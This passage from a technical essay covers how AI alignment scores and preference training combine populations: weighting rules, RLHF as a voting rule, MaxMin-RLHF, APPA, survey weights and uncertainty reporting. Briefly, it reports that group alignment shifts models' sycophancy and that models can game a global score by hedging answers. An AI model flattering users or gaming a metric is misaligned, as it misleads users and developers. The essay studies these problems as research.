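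The person-weighted average fails when whole populations exchange scores. If A and D exchanged theirs, X's global score would fall from 0.778 to 0.420, and Z would win with 0.584.

The minimum breaks separability whenever two models share a lowest score. If both score 0.40 in D and higher everywhere else, they tie, however much better one is in A, B and C. If both scored 0.90 in D, their scores in the other populations could decide the order. Leximin avoids this problem because it compares the next-lowest scores when the lowest scores tie.

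Splitting A into four identical provinces already made X overtake Y under the equally weighted average. The same split gives X a four-to-three majority over both Y and Z. Under average rank, X overtakes Y only when A is split into six provinces, which gives X an average rank of 1.67 and Y 1.78.

Leximin fails less obviously, because splitting a population in two can reverse the models' ranking. Suppose one model scores 0.50 in one population and 0.90 in another, while a second model scores 0.60 and 0.50. Under leximin, the first model ranks higher, because the lowest scores tie and 0.90 beats 0.60. If the first population splits in two, the first model has scores of 0.50, 0.50 and 0.90 and the second has 0.60, 0.60 and 0.50. The second model then ranks higher, because its second-lowest score is 0.60 and the first model's is 0.50.

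A generalised mean with person weights and an ε above 0 meets every criterion except the two kinds of equal treatment. It would treat persons equally if it used each person's score instead of population averages, but many studies do not report individual scores.

### Persons and populations cannot both count equally

None of the six rules in the table treats both persons and populations equally, and the reason also applies to other rules. In a case with two models and only populations A and D, the first model scores 1 for everyone in A and 0 for everyone in D, and the second does the reverse. If the populations exchanged scores, each model would have the other's current scores, so a rule that treats populations equally must declare a tie.

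Treating persons equally favors the first model rather than a tie. The five million people in D, who are better off with the second model, balance five million of the people in A. The other 895 million people in A are all better off with the first model, and a tie would ignore them. The two criteria agree in this case only if A and D have the same number of people.

A weighted average with a size exponent strictly between 0 and 1 meets neither criterion when sizes differ. A developer may still want such a compromise, but has to defend it as one and can't claim that it treats everyone equally in either sense.

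### Labels already carry weights

Developers also combine people's preferences when they train models, often without choosing how much weight to give each person. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a reward model to predict their choices. The reward model gives each answer $y$ a number $r(y)$. The standard formula sets the probability that an annotator prefers $y$ to $z$ at $\sigma(r(y)-r(z))$, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ rises from 0 to 1.

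Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey research on which voting rule this method amounts to. In an idealised case, with unlimited comparisons and a reward that can vary freely for each answer, it ranks answers as the Borda count does. An answer's Borda score is the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative $z$. The rewards that fit the comparisons best satisfy

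$$\mathrm{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_z$ is the average over the alternatives. The right-hand side is the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every answer, so a higher Borda score always means a higher reward.

The pool of annotators therefore sets the weights. If population $k$ supplies a share $a_k$ of the comparisons, and all populations compare the same mix of answers, the pooled score is

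$$\mathrm{Borda}(y) = \sum_k a_k\,\mathrm{Borda}_k(y)$$

This is a weighted average with $a_k$ in place of $w_k$. A population without annotators has zero weight, and one that supplies half the labels has half the weight, whatever its size.

The five-population example also works for answers. Suppose annotators who prefer U, then V, then W supply 60% of the labels, and annotators who prefer V, then W, then U supply the rest. Against a randomly drawn rival, U wins 60% of the time and V wins 70%, so V earns the highest reward. If the first group supplied more than two thirds of the labels, U would come first. U would also come first if W, which could be a paraphrase of V, were removed, since U would then win 60% of the time and V 40%. Halpern and colleagues consider such near-duplicates a particular risk with language models, which easily produce many versions of one answer.

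Many developers first reduce the labels for each pair of answers to a majority vote. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many pairwise contests they win. U then comes first with only 60% of the labels in its favor. If annotators within each group agree, a group that supplies more than half of the labels decides every contest, however the other groups label the answers.

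Unlike in the idealised case, real reward models have to score answers that nobody has compared, so the reward for one answer depends on the rewards for others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, for some sets of answers and annotators, a simple linear reward model will rank one answer above another that every annotator prefers, which means the method can fail even the unanimity criterion.

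Pooled comparisons also limit which combining rules a developer can use. If annotators split evenly between two answers, they may all be nearly indifferent, or two camps may feel strongly in opposite directions. An inequality-averse rule requires distinguishing these cases, but a developer can't tell them apart with only one comparison per annotator. Under some assumptions, two comparisons per annotator are enough. A developer who wants to protect badly served groups therefore has to plan for this when collecting labels.

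### Choosing the rule openly

Every training method that combines preferences applies some aggregation rule, even if the developer didn't choose it. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should draw on social choice theory to choose the rule deliberately. They expect the resulting systems to be fairer, because more people's views count, better informed, because a diverse group is less likely to overlook something important, and more widely accepted. They warn that ad hoc methods could marginalise significant groups and create conflict.

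One proposal is to have several people rank the same answers, then combine their rankings with an explicit rule before training the reward model. Another is to predict how a representative sample of the population would rate each answer, then combine the predicted ratings. Under the second method, a group's weight would not depend on how many of its members happened to do the labelling, although the predictions could be wrong for groups with few annotators.

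Conitzer and colleagues also ask whether democratic norms carry over to AI. Voting theorists usually require anonymity, which means that swapping two voters' ballots doesn't change the result. This rules out weighted votes, but a developer might have reasons to give experienced evaluators more weight. For a global score, anonymity forbids person weighting if the voters are populations, but requires it for an average if the voters are people.

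One objection is that social choice theory offers many criteria and no way to decide which matter most. Conitzer and colleagues themselves give an example in which 23 voters rank three options, and three well-known voting rules each put a different option first. Because there are respectable arguments for each rule, a developer who knows which one favours its own model can pick criteria that support that rule and present the result as principled.

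The same problem arises in the main example. Anyone who requires equal treatment of persons can use only one of the six rules, the person-weighted average, which selects X. Anyone who requires equal treatment of populations and stability under splitting has to use the minimum, which selects Z. Anyone who gives up stability under splitting to get separability can use the equally weighted average, which selects Y, or leximin, which selects Z.

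The criteria can still improve the decision if the developer settles them, like the list of populations, before seeing the scores. People then won't know which model their answer favours when they discuss whether redrawing a border should be able to change the winner.

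## Using the global score to train or select models

When a developer trains models to raise a global score, or releases whichever candidate scores highest, the score also determines which populations get better answers. The developer's effort goes to the populations where the same amount of work raises the score most.

In the invented example, a gain of 0.01 in A adds 0.009 to a model's person-weighted average. D's score would have to rise by 1.8 to add as much, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer who follows this average will work on D only if a gain there takes less than 1/180 of the effort of an equal gain in A. Under equal weighting, a gain counts the same in every population, so developers will work on the populations that are easiest to improve, probably those with plenty of text and survey data. Under the minimum rule, raising Model X's 0.40 in D raises the global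 score until D reaches 0.50, X's score in C, after which further gains in D alone add nothing.

Training on the global score can also reward changes that have little to do with anyone's opinions. An even split scores well in divided populations, so a model can raise its score by splitting its answers evenly on questions where it can't predict people's answers. Keeping some questions, and ideally a whole survey, out of training makes it easier to spot gains that don't carry over, but this kind of hedging also works on new questions.

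### Training for the worst-off group

Ordinary preference training brought no systematic gain in accuracy or evenness in the study by Jian and colleagues, so a developer who wants to protect badly served groups has to design for it. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to build the minimum rule, which guards against neglect of the worst-served group, into training. It argues that one reward model cannot serve groups that disagree. Pooling weights each group by the share of labels it supplies, so the reward model ends up closer to the majority. Suppose 90% of a majority and 10% of a minority prefer the first of two answers, and the majority supplies 80% of the labels. The reward model learns the weighted average, 74%, which is 16 points from the majority's view and 64 points from the minority's.

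Chakraborty and colleagues derive a lower bound on the distance between the shared reward model's parameters $\phi$ and the parameters $\phi_u$ that would fit group $u$:

$$\lVert \phi - \phi_u \rVert \;\ge\; \frac{\delta\,(1-\eta_u)}{4B}$$

Here $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the labels, $\delta$ measures how distinctive its preferences are, and $B$ caps the size of the numerical features that describe an answer. With two groups, $\delta$ is the distance between their preferences and is the same for both, so the bound is four times as high for a group with 20% of the labels as for one with 80%. A further theorem extends the argument to the finished language model. Collecting more labels in the same proportions does not help, because the bound holds even with unlimited data.

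Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Choose a number of groups and start with one reward model for each. Assign every annotator to the group whose reward model makes that annotator's choices most probable.
2. Refit each reward model to the choices of its own annotators, then reassign the annotators. Repeat until the groups settle.
3. Find the group with the lowest expected reward under the current language model and update the model to raise that reward. Then check again which group is worst off. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

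In a small experiment, GPT-2 learned to write film reviews for an 80% majority that liked positive reviews and a 20% minority that liked short ones. It wrote positive but long reviews when trained with a single reward model, and positive, short ones with the new algorithm. This was an easy case because the majority hardly cared about length and the minority hardly cared about tone, so neither group had to give anything up.

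A larger experiment used Tulu 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4 acting as the annotators. The table shows how accurately a single reward model predicted each group's preferences as the groups became more unequal. The last column weights the two accuracies by the groups' shares of users.

| Majority to minority | Majority | Minority | Average, equal weighting | Average, person weighting |
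|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 | 0.648 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 | 0.685 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 | 0.689 |

Chakraborty and colleagues report the equally weighted average, which falls steadily. The person-weighted average ends slightly above where it began, even though the minority's accuracy has dropped below 0.5, the accuracy of random guessing.

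GPT-4 then compared the trained models' answers with those of the original Tulu 2. For one pair of groups, the model trained on the 10:1 mix won 55.1% of comparisons by the majority's standards and 45.1% by the minority's. The MaxMin model won 57.5% and 60.0%. The minority also gained on the two other pairs, without any loss to the majority.

However, the MaxMin reward models were trained on an even mix of users. Single-reward training on the same mix had a 52.0% win rate for the second group, so the fairer estimate of the gain is 8 points rather than 15. On the other two pairs, the gain is 2 to 3 points, which could be noise with 50 test prompts. The experiment also doesn't show that the algorithm can find a group that makes up a tenth of the annotators.

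Step 3 has a deeper problem because it compares reward levels across groups, while a reward model predicts choices from the differences between rewards. Adding 5 to all of one group's rewards leaves every prediction the same but can change which group looks worst off. The developer therefore has to set a common zero, for instance by measuring each group's gain over the original model, and that choice can determine which groups the training helps.

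### Weights that follow the scores

Training for the worst-off group ignores all the other groups at each step. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, give every group some weight and adjust the weights as training proceeds. Each group scores the model's answers using its own data, which it does not have to share. The method keeps a running average $h_g$ of each group's scores and sets the weights to

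$$\alpha_g = \frac{e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}}{\sum_j e^{(1-h_j)/0.1}}$$

A group that scores 0.10 lower than another gets 2.7 times the other group's weight. With Model X's scores, group D would get 66% of the weight, C 24%, B 9% and A 1%. Population size does not affect the weights. When the groups' scores are nearly equal, the method switches to a plain average.

Srewa and colleagues trained three small models on two sets of survey questions, GlobalOpinionQA for countries and Santurkar and colleagues' data for US social groups. The models had to predict either the share of people who chose each answer or the order of the answers by popularity. Each cell in the table gives the average score across groups, then the lowest group's score.

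| Task and model | Trained on the average | Trained on the minimum | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, answer shares, Gemma 2 2B | 0.839 / 0.812 | 0.834 / 0.808 | **0.861 / 0.843** |
| Countries, answer shares, Qwen3 0.6B | 0.726 / 0.706 | 0.810 / 0.786 | **0.824 / 0.809** |
| US groups, answer order, Gemma 2 2B | **0.518** / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / **0.315** |
| US groups, answer order, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / **0.294** | **0.499** / 0.285 |

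APPA had both the highest average and the highest minimum in most set-ups, but not all. When Qwen3 predicted answer shares for US groups, for example, training on the minimum gave a higher average than APPA (0.823 versus 0.780).

Surprisingly, training Gemma on the minimum gave a slightly lower minimum across countries than training it on the average, probably because the minimum uses feedback from only one group at a time. So the rule a developer uses to judge models is not necessarily the best one for training them.

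These scores compare the models with predictions of people's answers. Many countries answered only some of the questions, so Srewa and colleagues used another model to predict each group's answers, and used those predictions in both training and the final test. A model that learned the predictor's mistakes about Nigeria would get a high score for Nigeria.

### Comparing each group with its own best outcome

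The minimum rule can spend all its effort on a group that no available answer would satisfy. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, instead compare each group's welfare with the best that the group could have had. They consider one prompt with a fixed set of possible answers. A lottery gives each answer with a certain probability, and some lotteries may be off limits because they stray too far from the original model. The distortion for group $k$ is

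$$\text{distortion}_k = \frac{W_k^{*}}{W_k}$$

where $W_k$ is the average utility that the group's members get and $W_k^{*}$ is the highest average that any single permitted lottery would give them. A distortion of 1.25 means that the group gets 80% of its best outcome.

This resembles dividing each population's scores by the best score in that population, which made Y the winner under the minimum rule. Here, though, the benchmark depends on the permitted answers, so adding a competitor cannot change it.

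The method learns from one comparison per user. As the number of users grows, the distortion of every group falls to at most

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{\beta}+1}{e^{\beta}-1}$$

where β measures how reliably people choose the answer they like better. The limit is 1.08 at β = 1 and 2.07 at β = 4, and it keeps growing with β. It may seem odd that more reliable choices weaken the guarantee. But someone who always picks the preferred answer reveals nothing about how strongly they prefer it. No method can promise a better limit for every possible case, although the distortion approaches 1 for a group whose members nearly all share a permitted favourite.

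The guarantee assumes that the developer names the groups before training and can see which groups each user belongs to, both in training and in use. It also assumes that users' choices follow the standard formula for comparisons, with the same β for everyone. Small groups require more data if the developer samples users at random. The developer would have to collect 180 times as many comparisons in total to reach the same statistical error for D as for A.

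In their main experiment, Brodkey and colleagues took 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees and simulated one comparison per person. They measured distortion in six overlapping groups, defined by characteristics such as age and coffee expertise. The worst group's distortion averaged 1.08 under their method and 1.28 under a method that serves everyone the same lottery. Serving the coffees at random gave 1.12, so optimising for the whole population left the worst-served group worse off than not optimising. The simulated choices contained no errors, a case the theory's guarantees don't cover, but the results were similar when choices included errors at β = 4 (1.09 against 1.27).

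A perfect result can still leave a group poorly served, as it can when dividing by the best score. If every possible answer is poor for D, giving D the least bad one still achieves a distortion of 1.

### What standard training balances

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) ask how welfare would change if a developer gave slightly more weight to one training source, meaning one person's response to one comparison. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of fixed features of the model's answer, and that someone has already decided how much each person's welfare counts.

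Under standard training, the average welfare effect of the sources, weighted by their shares of the data, is zero. For example, if three sources make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the data and their effects are +2, −2 and −2, the average is 1 − 0.6 − 0.4 = 0. The developer could still raise welfare by giving the largest source more weight. If the weighting were optimal for welfare, all three effects would be zero.

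The zero average is not evidence that training has reached a good balance. Increasing every source in proportion to its current share doesn't change the data mix, so the effects must cancel out whether the mix is good or bad.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that if people use the model for the same kinds of question it was trained on, standard training affects everyone's welfare exactly as if the model answered each question by copying a randomly drawn labeller. Copying one labeller takes no account of how much is at stake for everyone else.

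A developer can do better by maximising average welfare subject to a floor for each person, much like the right to a minimum score. This has the same solution as maximising a weighted average that gives extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below their floor. The developer can therefore set the floor and derive the weights from it, instead of guessing how much weight D needs.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested floors on individual welfare using the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared language models' answers. Standard training and plain welfare maximisation both left some people worse off than if the model had chosen at random. Floors prevented this but lowered average welfare, and stricter floors lowered it more. Most of the loss came from protecting a small number of people.

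### What protection costs and whom it misses

How much the majority loses depends on how much the groups' wishes conflict. In the film review experiment, the majority lost almost nothing. In the invented example, replacing X with Z raises D's score by 0.18 and lowers A's by 0.20. A has 180 times as many people as D.

*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) gives some evidence from votes on real models. Its method selects a mixture of models, each with its own probability of serving a user. Giving more emphasis to the groups with the lowest win rates raised the worst group's win rate on new votes and modestly lowered win rates for the best-served groups. The groups disagreed about which models they preferred. Non-English groups, for example, substantially preferred Gemini 2.0 Flash to Claude Opus 4, which was stronger overall.

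These methods protect only the groups they are given or can detect. If the developer lists the four countries in the example as the groups, APPA and the method of Brodkey and colleagues both treat A as one group and don't separately protect its minority of 90 million. MaxMin-RLHF could detect that minority from its members' choices, but only if the developer allows for enough groups and the minority supplies enough labels. Brodkey and colleagues allow groups to overlap, so a developer can add the minority to the list while keeping A as a whole, and a longer list requires only slightly more data. The developer still has to know that the minority exists and be able to recognise its members.

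### Serving populations different behaviour

Many of these conflicts disappear if different users can get different answers. Brodkey and colleagues give an example with two answers and two equally common types of user, where each type values a different answer and places no value on the other. Any lottery over the two answers that is the same for all users yields an average utility of 0.5, but giving each type its preferred answer yields 1.

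In the invented example, a developer could serve X in A, Y in B and C, and Z in D, giving each population the model that suits it best. This does at least as well as any single model under all three rules. But suppose the developer can maintain only two of the models.

| Models on offer | Average, person weighting | Average, equal weighting | Minimum rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | **0.794** | **0.700** | 0.45 |
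| X and Z | 0.782 | 0.653 | **0.58** |
| Y and Z | 0.660 | 0.695 | **0.58** |
| All three | 0.795 | 0.733 | 0.58 |

A developer using either average would select X and Y, which leaves D at 0.45, while one using the minimum rule would have to include Z. Adding Z to X and Y raises the person-weighted average by less than 0.001, so a developer using that average has almost no reason to build a version for D. Adaptation reduces the need for a single compromise, but someone still has to decide which versions are worth building.

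*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) trains a separate reward model for each country's point of view. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) adapts a model without training it. For each of 20 countries, the researchers wrote four descriptions of people based on the World Values Survey, one for each of three age groups and one for the country as a whole. Their method moves the model's answers to trolley dilemmas towards the average of its answers under the four descriptions, and towards its earlier answers for the same country.

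Misalignment with people's choices fell for all seven models tested, by 10% to 24% for six of them. These figures are averages that weight each country equally. Misalignment rose in zero to six of the 20 countries, depending on the model.

Much of the improvement also seems to have depended little on the particular country. Misalignment fell from 0.453 to 0.362 for a 7-billion-parameter model, and in a separate test, using the profile of a random or very different country raised misalignment by only 0.001 to 0.003. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the wrong profile raised it by about 0.02. Dao-Sy and colleagues note that a model can reduce misalignment on this measure just by giving less extreme answers.

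Adapting a model to one group can also change its sycophancy, its tendency to flatter or agree with users. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) tested 156 combinations of base model, target group and alignment method, and found such changes even on prompts that gave no hint of the user's group. The changes differed between groups, so two versions of a model with equal alignment scores may not be equally honest with users.

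A country's version can also fail people in that country. The minority in A would get the version that suits A's majority unless the system knew who they were. Dao-Sy and colleagues warn against inferring anyone's values from their nationality and recommend using people's own stated preferences where possible.

Some decisions cannot be adapted to each person because they affect several people at once. A post either stays online or comes down, and a donated kidney goes to one patient. A developer whose model makes such decisions has to combine conflicting preferences into one answer, even if the model has many versions.

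## Measuring uncertainty and reporting the result

The scores in the invented example have so far been exact. Real scores contain errors from both the survey and the model, and the combining rule determines which errors matter most.

### Where the errors come from

The simplest problem is having too few respondents. The European Social Survey's *Round 11 Sampling Guidelines* (2022) require an effective sample of at least 1,500 people per country, or 800 in countries with fewer than two million people aged 15 and over. The effective sample is the size of a simple random sample that would be equally precise. It shrinks when interviewers visit several people in one neighbourhood, because neighbours tend to give similar answers. For this effect alone,

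$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(b-1)\rho}$$

where $n$ is the number of interviews, $b$ is the number per neighbourhood and $\rho$ measures how alike neighbours are. With $b = 10$ and $\rho = 0.05$, an effective sample of 1,500 takes 2,175 interviews.

Small samples also push alignment scores down. Suppose a population splits 50 to 50 on a yes-or-no question and a model matches it perfectly. The survey result will fall a little above or below the true split, and either error lowers the score. The model's expected score is 0.99 with 1,500 respondents but 0.93 with 30, so a model can seem poorly aligned with a small group just because few of its members took part.

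More interviews don't correct an unrepresentative sample. In many countries, interviewers pick one adult at each sampled address, so someone who lives alone is twice as likely to be picked as someone who lives with one other adult. *Guide to Using Weights and Sample Design Indicators with ESS Data* (Kaminska, 2020) gives an example from Austria, where 19.5% of respondents never used the internet before weighting. Correcting for selection and non-response gave 16.6%, with a 95% interval from 14.6% to 18.8%, which excludes the uncorrected figure.

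A score also depends on which questions the survey asked. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, separates performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on all similar questions. According to NIST's summary of this work, *New Report*, two models may differ clearly on the first measure but not on the second. If a model's scores on 144 questions have a standard deviation of 0.20, their average has a standard error of about 0.017 as an estimate of the model's average on all similar questions, even if the entire country took part in the survey.

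The last source of error is the model, whose answers can change with the prompt. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked 12 models ten questions about values. For each model and question, they added the spread across repeated runs to the spread across 30 versions of the instructions. This total exceeded the spread between models in 49 of 117 cases. A change of tone alone moved one model by 2.4 units on a map of the world's cultures, about the distance between some countries. When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 departed from its first answer under 25 of the 29 other versions of the instructions.

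Averaging over many questions reduces this noise, which helps explain why the country scores that Liu and colleagues computed from 144 questions were highly correlated across prompts. But a prompt change that raised every country's score by the same amount wouldn't lower these correlations. It would leave the same country in last place, but it could reverse the order of two models.

Models also refuse questions. Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 versions. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), a study of simulated survey respondents, a model of the same size gave unusable answers to 85% of World Values Survey prompts when asked for a distribution. A score that leaves out these cases covers only the questions that received usable answers.

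### Stability, extrapolation and steerability

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested three assumptions behind studies of cultural alignment, using five leading models of the time.

The first assumption is that a model's answers are stable. Khan and colleagues took 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA and reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for an option's text instead of its number. Neither change affects the meaning, yet the average answer often moved by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also had the models rate job application letters rewritten to express opposite cultural values. Changing the number of rating points between four, five and six shifted the ratings significantly on five of six cultural dimensions, and asking for a reason first shifted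 them significantly on three.

The second assumption is that a match on some issues predicts a match on others. The models answered a cultural survey as people from 65 countries, and Khan and colleagues grouped similar countries, first using all six of the survey's dimensions and then every smaller set. Groupings based on only a few dimensions matched the full grouping only slightly better than chance. The same was true of real people's answers, so this is a limit of short surveys and not only of models.

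The third assumption is that prompts can steer a model towards a particular country's views. When models were told to answer as a typical person from one of 15 countries, their answers were on average 6.14 times as far from people's answers as the countries' answers were from one another. Optimising the prompt on half of the questions cut the ratio to 1.94. Part of the gap probably comes from comparing a national average, which tends to lie near the middle of the scale, with a model's single answer, which can lie at either end.

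An earlier study had reported that GPT-4o values lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4o to compare saving a person from one country with saving a person from another. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, it favoured some of the 11 countries over others. On a five-point scale, it chose "no preference" every time. A researcher could therefore make GPT-4o look biased or perfectly impartial by publishing only one of these results. The neutral answers don't prove impartiality, because a model may have learned to give them while still favouring some nationalities in other decisions.

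### Two kinds of survey weight

The Ghent study used the survey weights that correct each national sample but not those that adjust for population. Sample corrections belong in the population score $s_{m,k}$, and weights between countries belong in $w_k$.

The World Values Survey's instructions, as listed by IHSN, a catalogue of household surveys, give the example of a sample with 10% too many university-educated people, each of whom gets a weight of 0.90 to correct for this.

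For weights between countries, the European Social Survey's *Weighting* page gives the formula

$$\text{population weight} = \frac{\text{people aged 15 and over}}{10{,}000 \times \text{number of respondents}}$$

The survey's recommended default, the analysis weight, is this multiplied by the sample correction. A researcher who pools all respondents and applies the default is therefore using person weighting, perhaps without noticing.

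The World Values Survey provides weights for counting countries equally or by population. In IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023) entry for Germany, each of the 1,528 respondents has an "equilibration" weight of 0.654, which brings the country's total to 1,000. Giving every country that total weights them equally. With the population weight, each of Chile's 1,000 respondents represents 18,730 people, according to IHSN.

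### How the combining rule changes the error

Let $\sigma_k$ be the standard error of a model's score in population $k$. If the errors are independent, a weighted average has the standard error

$$\mathrm{SE}(G) = \sqrt{\sum_k w_k^2\,\sigma_k^2}$$

Suppose the standard errors in the invented example are 0.010 in A, 0.015 in B, 0.020 in C and 0.025 in D. The person-weighted and equally weighted averages then both have a standard error of about 0.009. Under person weighting, A's survey accounts for 98% of the variance. Under equal weighting, D's survey accounts for 46%, because a noisy sample of a small population gets the same weight as a precise sample of a large one. A developer with money for extra interviews should spend it in A under person weighting and in D under equal weighting.

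The minimum has a further problem, because the lowest observed score is often one that bad luck has pushed down. If $K$ populations all truly score $\mu$ with the same standard error $\sigma$, the expected minimum is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_k s_k\big] = \mu - \sigma\,e_K$$

where $e_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.03 for 4 populations and 2.31 for 59. With a true score of 0.60 everywhere and a standard error of 0.03, the expected minimum is therefore 0.57 for 4 populations and 0.53 for 59, although nobody is served worse than anyone else.

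The bias is largest when a model's scores are close together. In the example, X and Y score so much lower in D than elsewhere that D would give their lowest score in almost any survey, and their minimums are nearly unbiased. Z's scores are nearly equal, so its expected minimum is about 0.575 instead of 0.58, which makes the minimum rule slightly unfair to the most even model.

Measures of inequality between groups can come out too high when the scores are noisy. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, simulated 5,000 people divided into between 5 and 150 groups. All the measures they tested, including the gap between the best and worst groups, overstated the inequality, and the error grew as the groups got smaller. Subtracting the average squared standard error from the observed variance removes the variance's bias. If group scores have an observed standard deviation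 of 0.030 and each has a standard error of 0.020, the corrected standard deviation is about 0.022.

The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, doesn't solve this because resampling adds a second round of noise. In a simulation of 100 groups with equal true performance, the usual 95% bootstrap interval for the variance between groups missed the true value of zero in all 1,000 runs. After a correction for both rounds of noise, the interval included zero in more than 99% of runs.

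A developer can still put bounds on the minimum. The lower bound is the lowest value obtained by subtracting 1.96 standard errors from each population's score. It is too high less than 2.5% of the time, however many populations there are, because this can happen only if the bound for the truly lowest population is too high. The upper bound needs a correction for the number of populations, since any of them could score low by chance. With four populations, it is enough to add 2.50 standard errors to each score and take the lowest result. The resulting intervals for the minimum are 0.35 to 0.46 for X, 0.40 to 0.51 for Y and 0.53 to 0.62 for Z.

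### Partial pooling

Partial pooling reduces noise by moving each population's score towards the average of all of them:

$$\hat{s}_k = M + \frac{T^2}{T^2 + \sigma_k^2}\,(s_k - M)$$

Here $M$ is the average score and $T$ is the standard deviation of the true scores. Pooling moves noisy scores much closer to $M$ but barely changes precise ones. If all populations have the same true score, pooling also removes most of the bias in the minimum score.

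Pooling can greatly reduce total error. The textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* uses the early-season batting averages of 18 baseball players to predict their averages for the rest of the season. Pooling cut the total squared error by 72%. But in a simulation with nine similar cases and one outlier, pooling improved the estimates for the nine and nearly doubled the squared error for the outlier.

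In alignment scores, the outlier may be a minority that the model serves badly. Suppose a survey on one topic reaches 30 people from A's minority of 90 million, and Model X scores 0.35 for them with a standard error of 0.09. The average across groups is 0.80, and earlier surveys suggest that true group scores have a standard deviation of 0.05. The formula gives

$$0.80 + \frac{0.05^2}{0.05^2 + 0.09^2}\,(0.35 - 0.80) = 0.69$$

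If the minority's true score is 0.35, pooling has hidden most of the shortfall. With 300 respondents, the pooled score would be 0.46. *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026) points out that small groups also have little influence on the average their scores are pulled towards, because the method gives less weight to groups that are measured imprecisely.

One compromise is to let no score move by more than one standard error. The minority's score would then be 0.44. In the baseball data, this limit loses only about 10% of the benefit of pooling. *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (2025) proposes another compromise, which is to assume from the start that extreme cases are fairly likely, so that pooling affects them less.

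Refusing to pool isn't always safer for minorities. According to *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024), researchers tend to leave out very small groups or merge them into a category such as "other", which hides them completely. The best course is to publish the original and pooled scores side by side and interview more people from any group whose two scores differ widely.

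### What to report

The first step is to check whether one model scores higher than the others in every population. If it does, it ranks first under every weighted average, at every ε and under the minimum rule, so nobody has to agree on the weights. It may still score lower than another model in a group that the survey missed.

A lead in every population is hard to prove when there are many of them. If one model is better than another in all 66 countries, and each country's survey independently has a 90% chance of showing this, the chance that all 66 surveys show it is about 0.1%. A developer can instead report how many populations the model clearly leads in, how many it clearly trails in, and how many are too close to call.

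If no model leads everywhere, the report should say which rule decides and include:

- every population's score with an interval, the number of respondents and the share of questions the model didn't answer
- the people whom the survey left out, and groups too small to score
- the weights and the reason for them
- the person-weighted average, the equally weighted average and the minimum
- the values of τ and ε at which the ranking changes
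- the results under at least one other prompt, as Nguyen and Ahmad recommend.

Intervals for the gap between two models should come from the differences in their scores. Both models are scored against the same respondents on the same questions, so part of the error usually cancels out.

### A model report for X, Y and Z

A report on the invented example could look like this, assuming that the models' errors are independent.

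| Population | People (millions) | Model X | Model Y | Model Z | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | **0.80** | 0.65 | 0.60 | ±0.02 |
| B | 80 | 0.60 | **0.75** | 0.62 | ±0.03 |
| C | 15 | 0.50 | **0.80** | 0.61 | ±0.04 |
| D | 5 | 0.40 | 0.45 | **0.58** | ±0.05 |
| Average, person weighting | | **0.78** | 0.66 | 0.60 | ±0.02 |
| Average, equal weighting | | 0.58 | **0.66** | 0.60 | ±0.02 |
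| Minimum | | 0.40 | 0.45 | **0.58** | see text |

> No model leads in every population, so the winner depends on the aggregation rule. Before testing, the developer chose the person-weighted average because the model will advise individuals, who should count equally. X wins under this rule. It scores 0.20 higher than Z in A and 0.18 lower in D. Y wins with equal weighting, and X and Y change places at a τ of 0.34 (95% interval 0.26 to 0.41). With equal weighting, Z overtakes Y at an ε of 3.6 (about 1.8 to 7.5). Z also wins under the minimum rule, scoring between 0.53 and 0.62, against 0.40 to 0.51 for Y and 0.35 to 0.46 for X. The survey excluded people in prisons and nursing homes. It also reached too few members of A's minority of 90 million to score them separately, so the true minimum may be lower for any of the models. All models answered every question, and two other prompts produced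 the same winners.

Each winner's lead is larger than the error in the scores, so the rules would probably still produce different winners after more interviews in the same four populations. But scores for A's minority could change the winner under the minimum rule.

### Signs that the weights came after the results

A researcher who can choose from three prompts, two distance measures and three weightings has 18 possible rankings and needs to publish only one. Khan and colleagues therefore recommend registering the plan in advance. Without a registered plan, readers should look for these signs:

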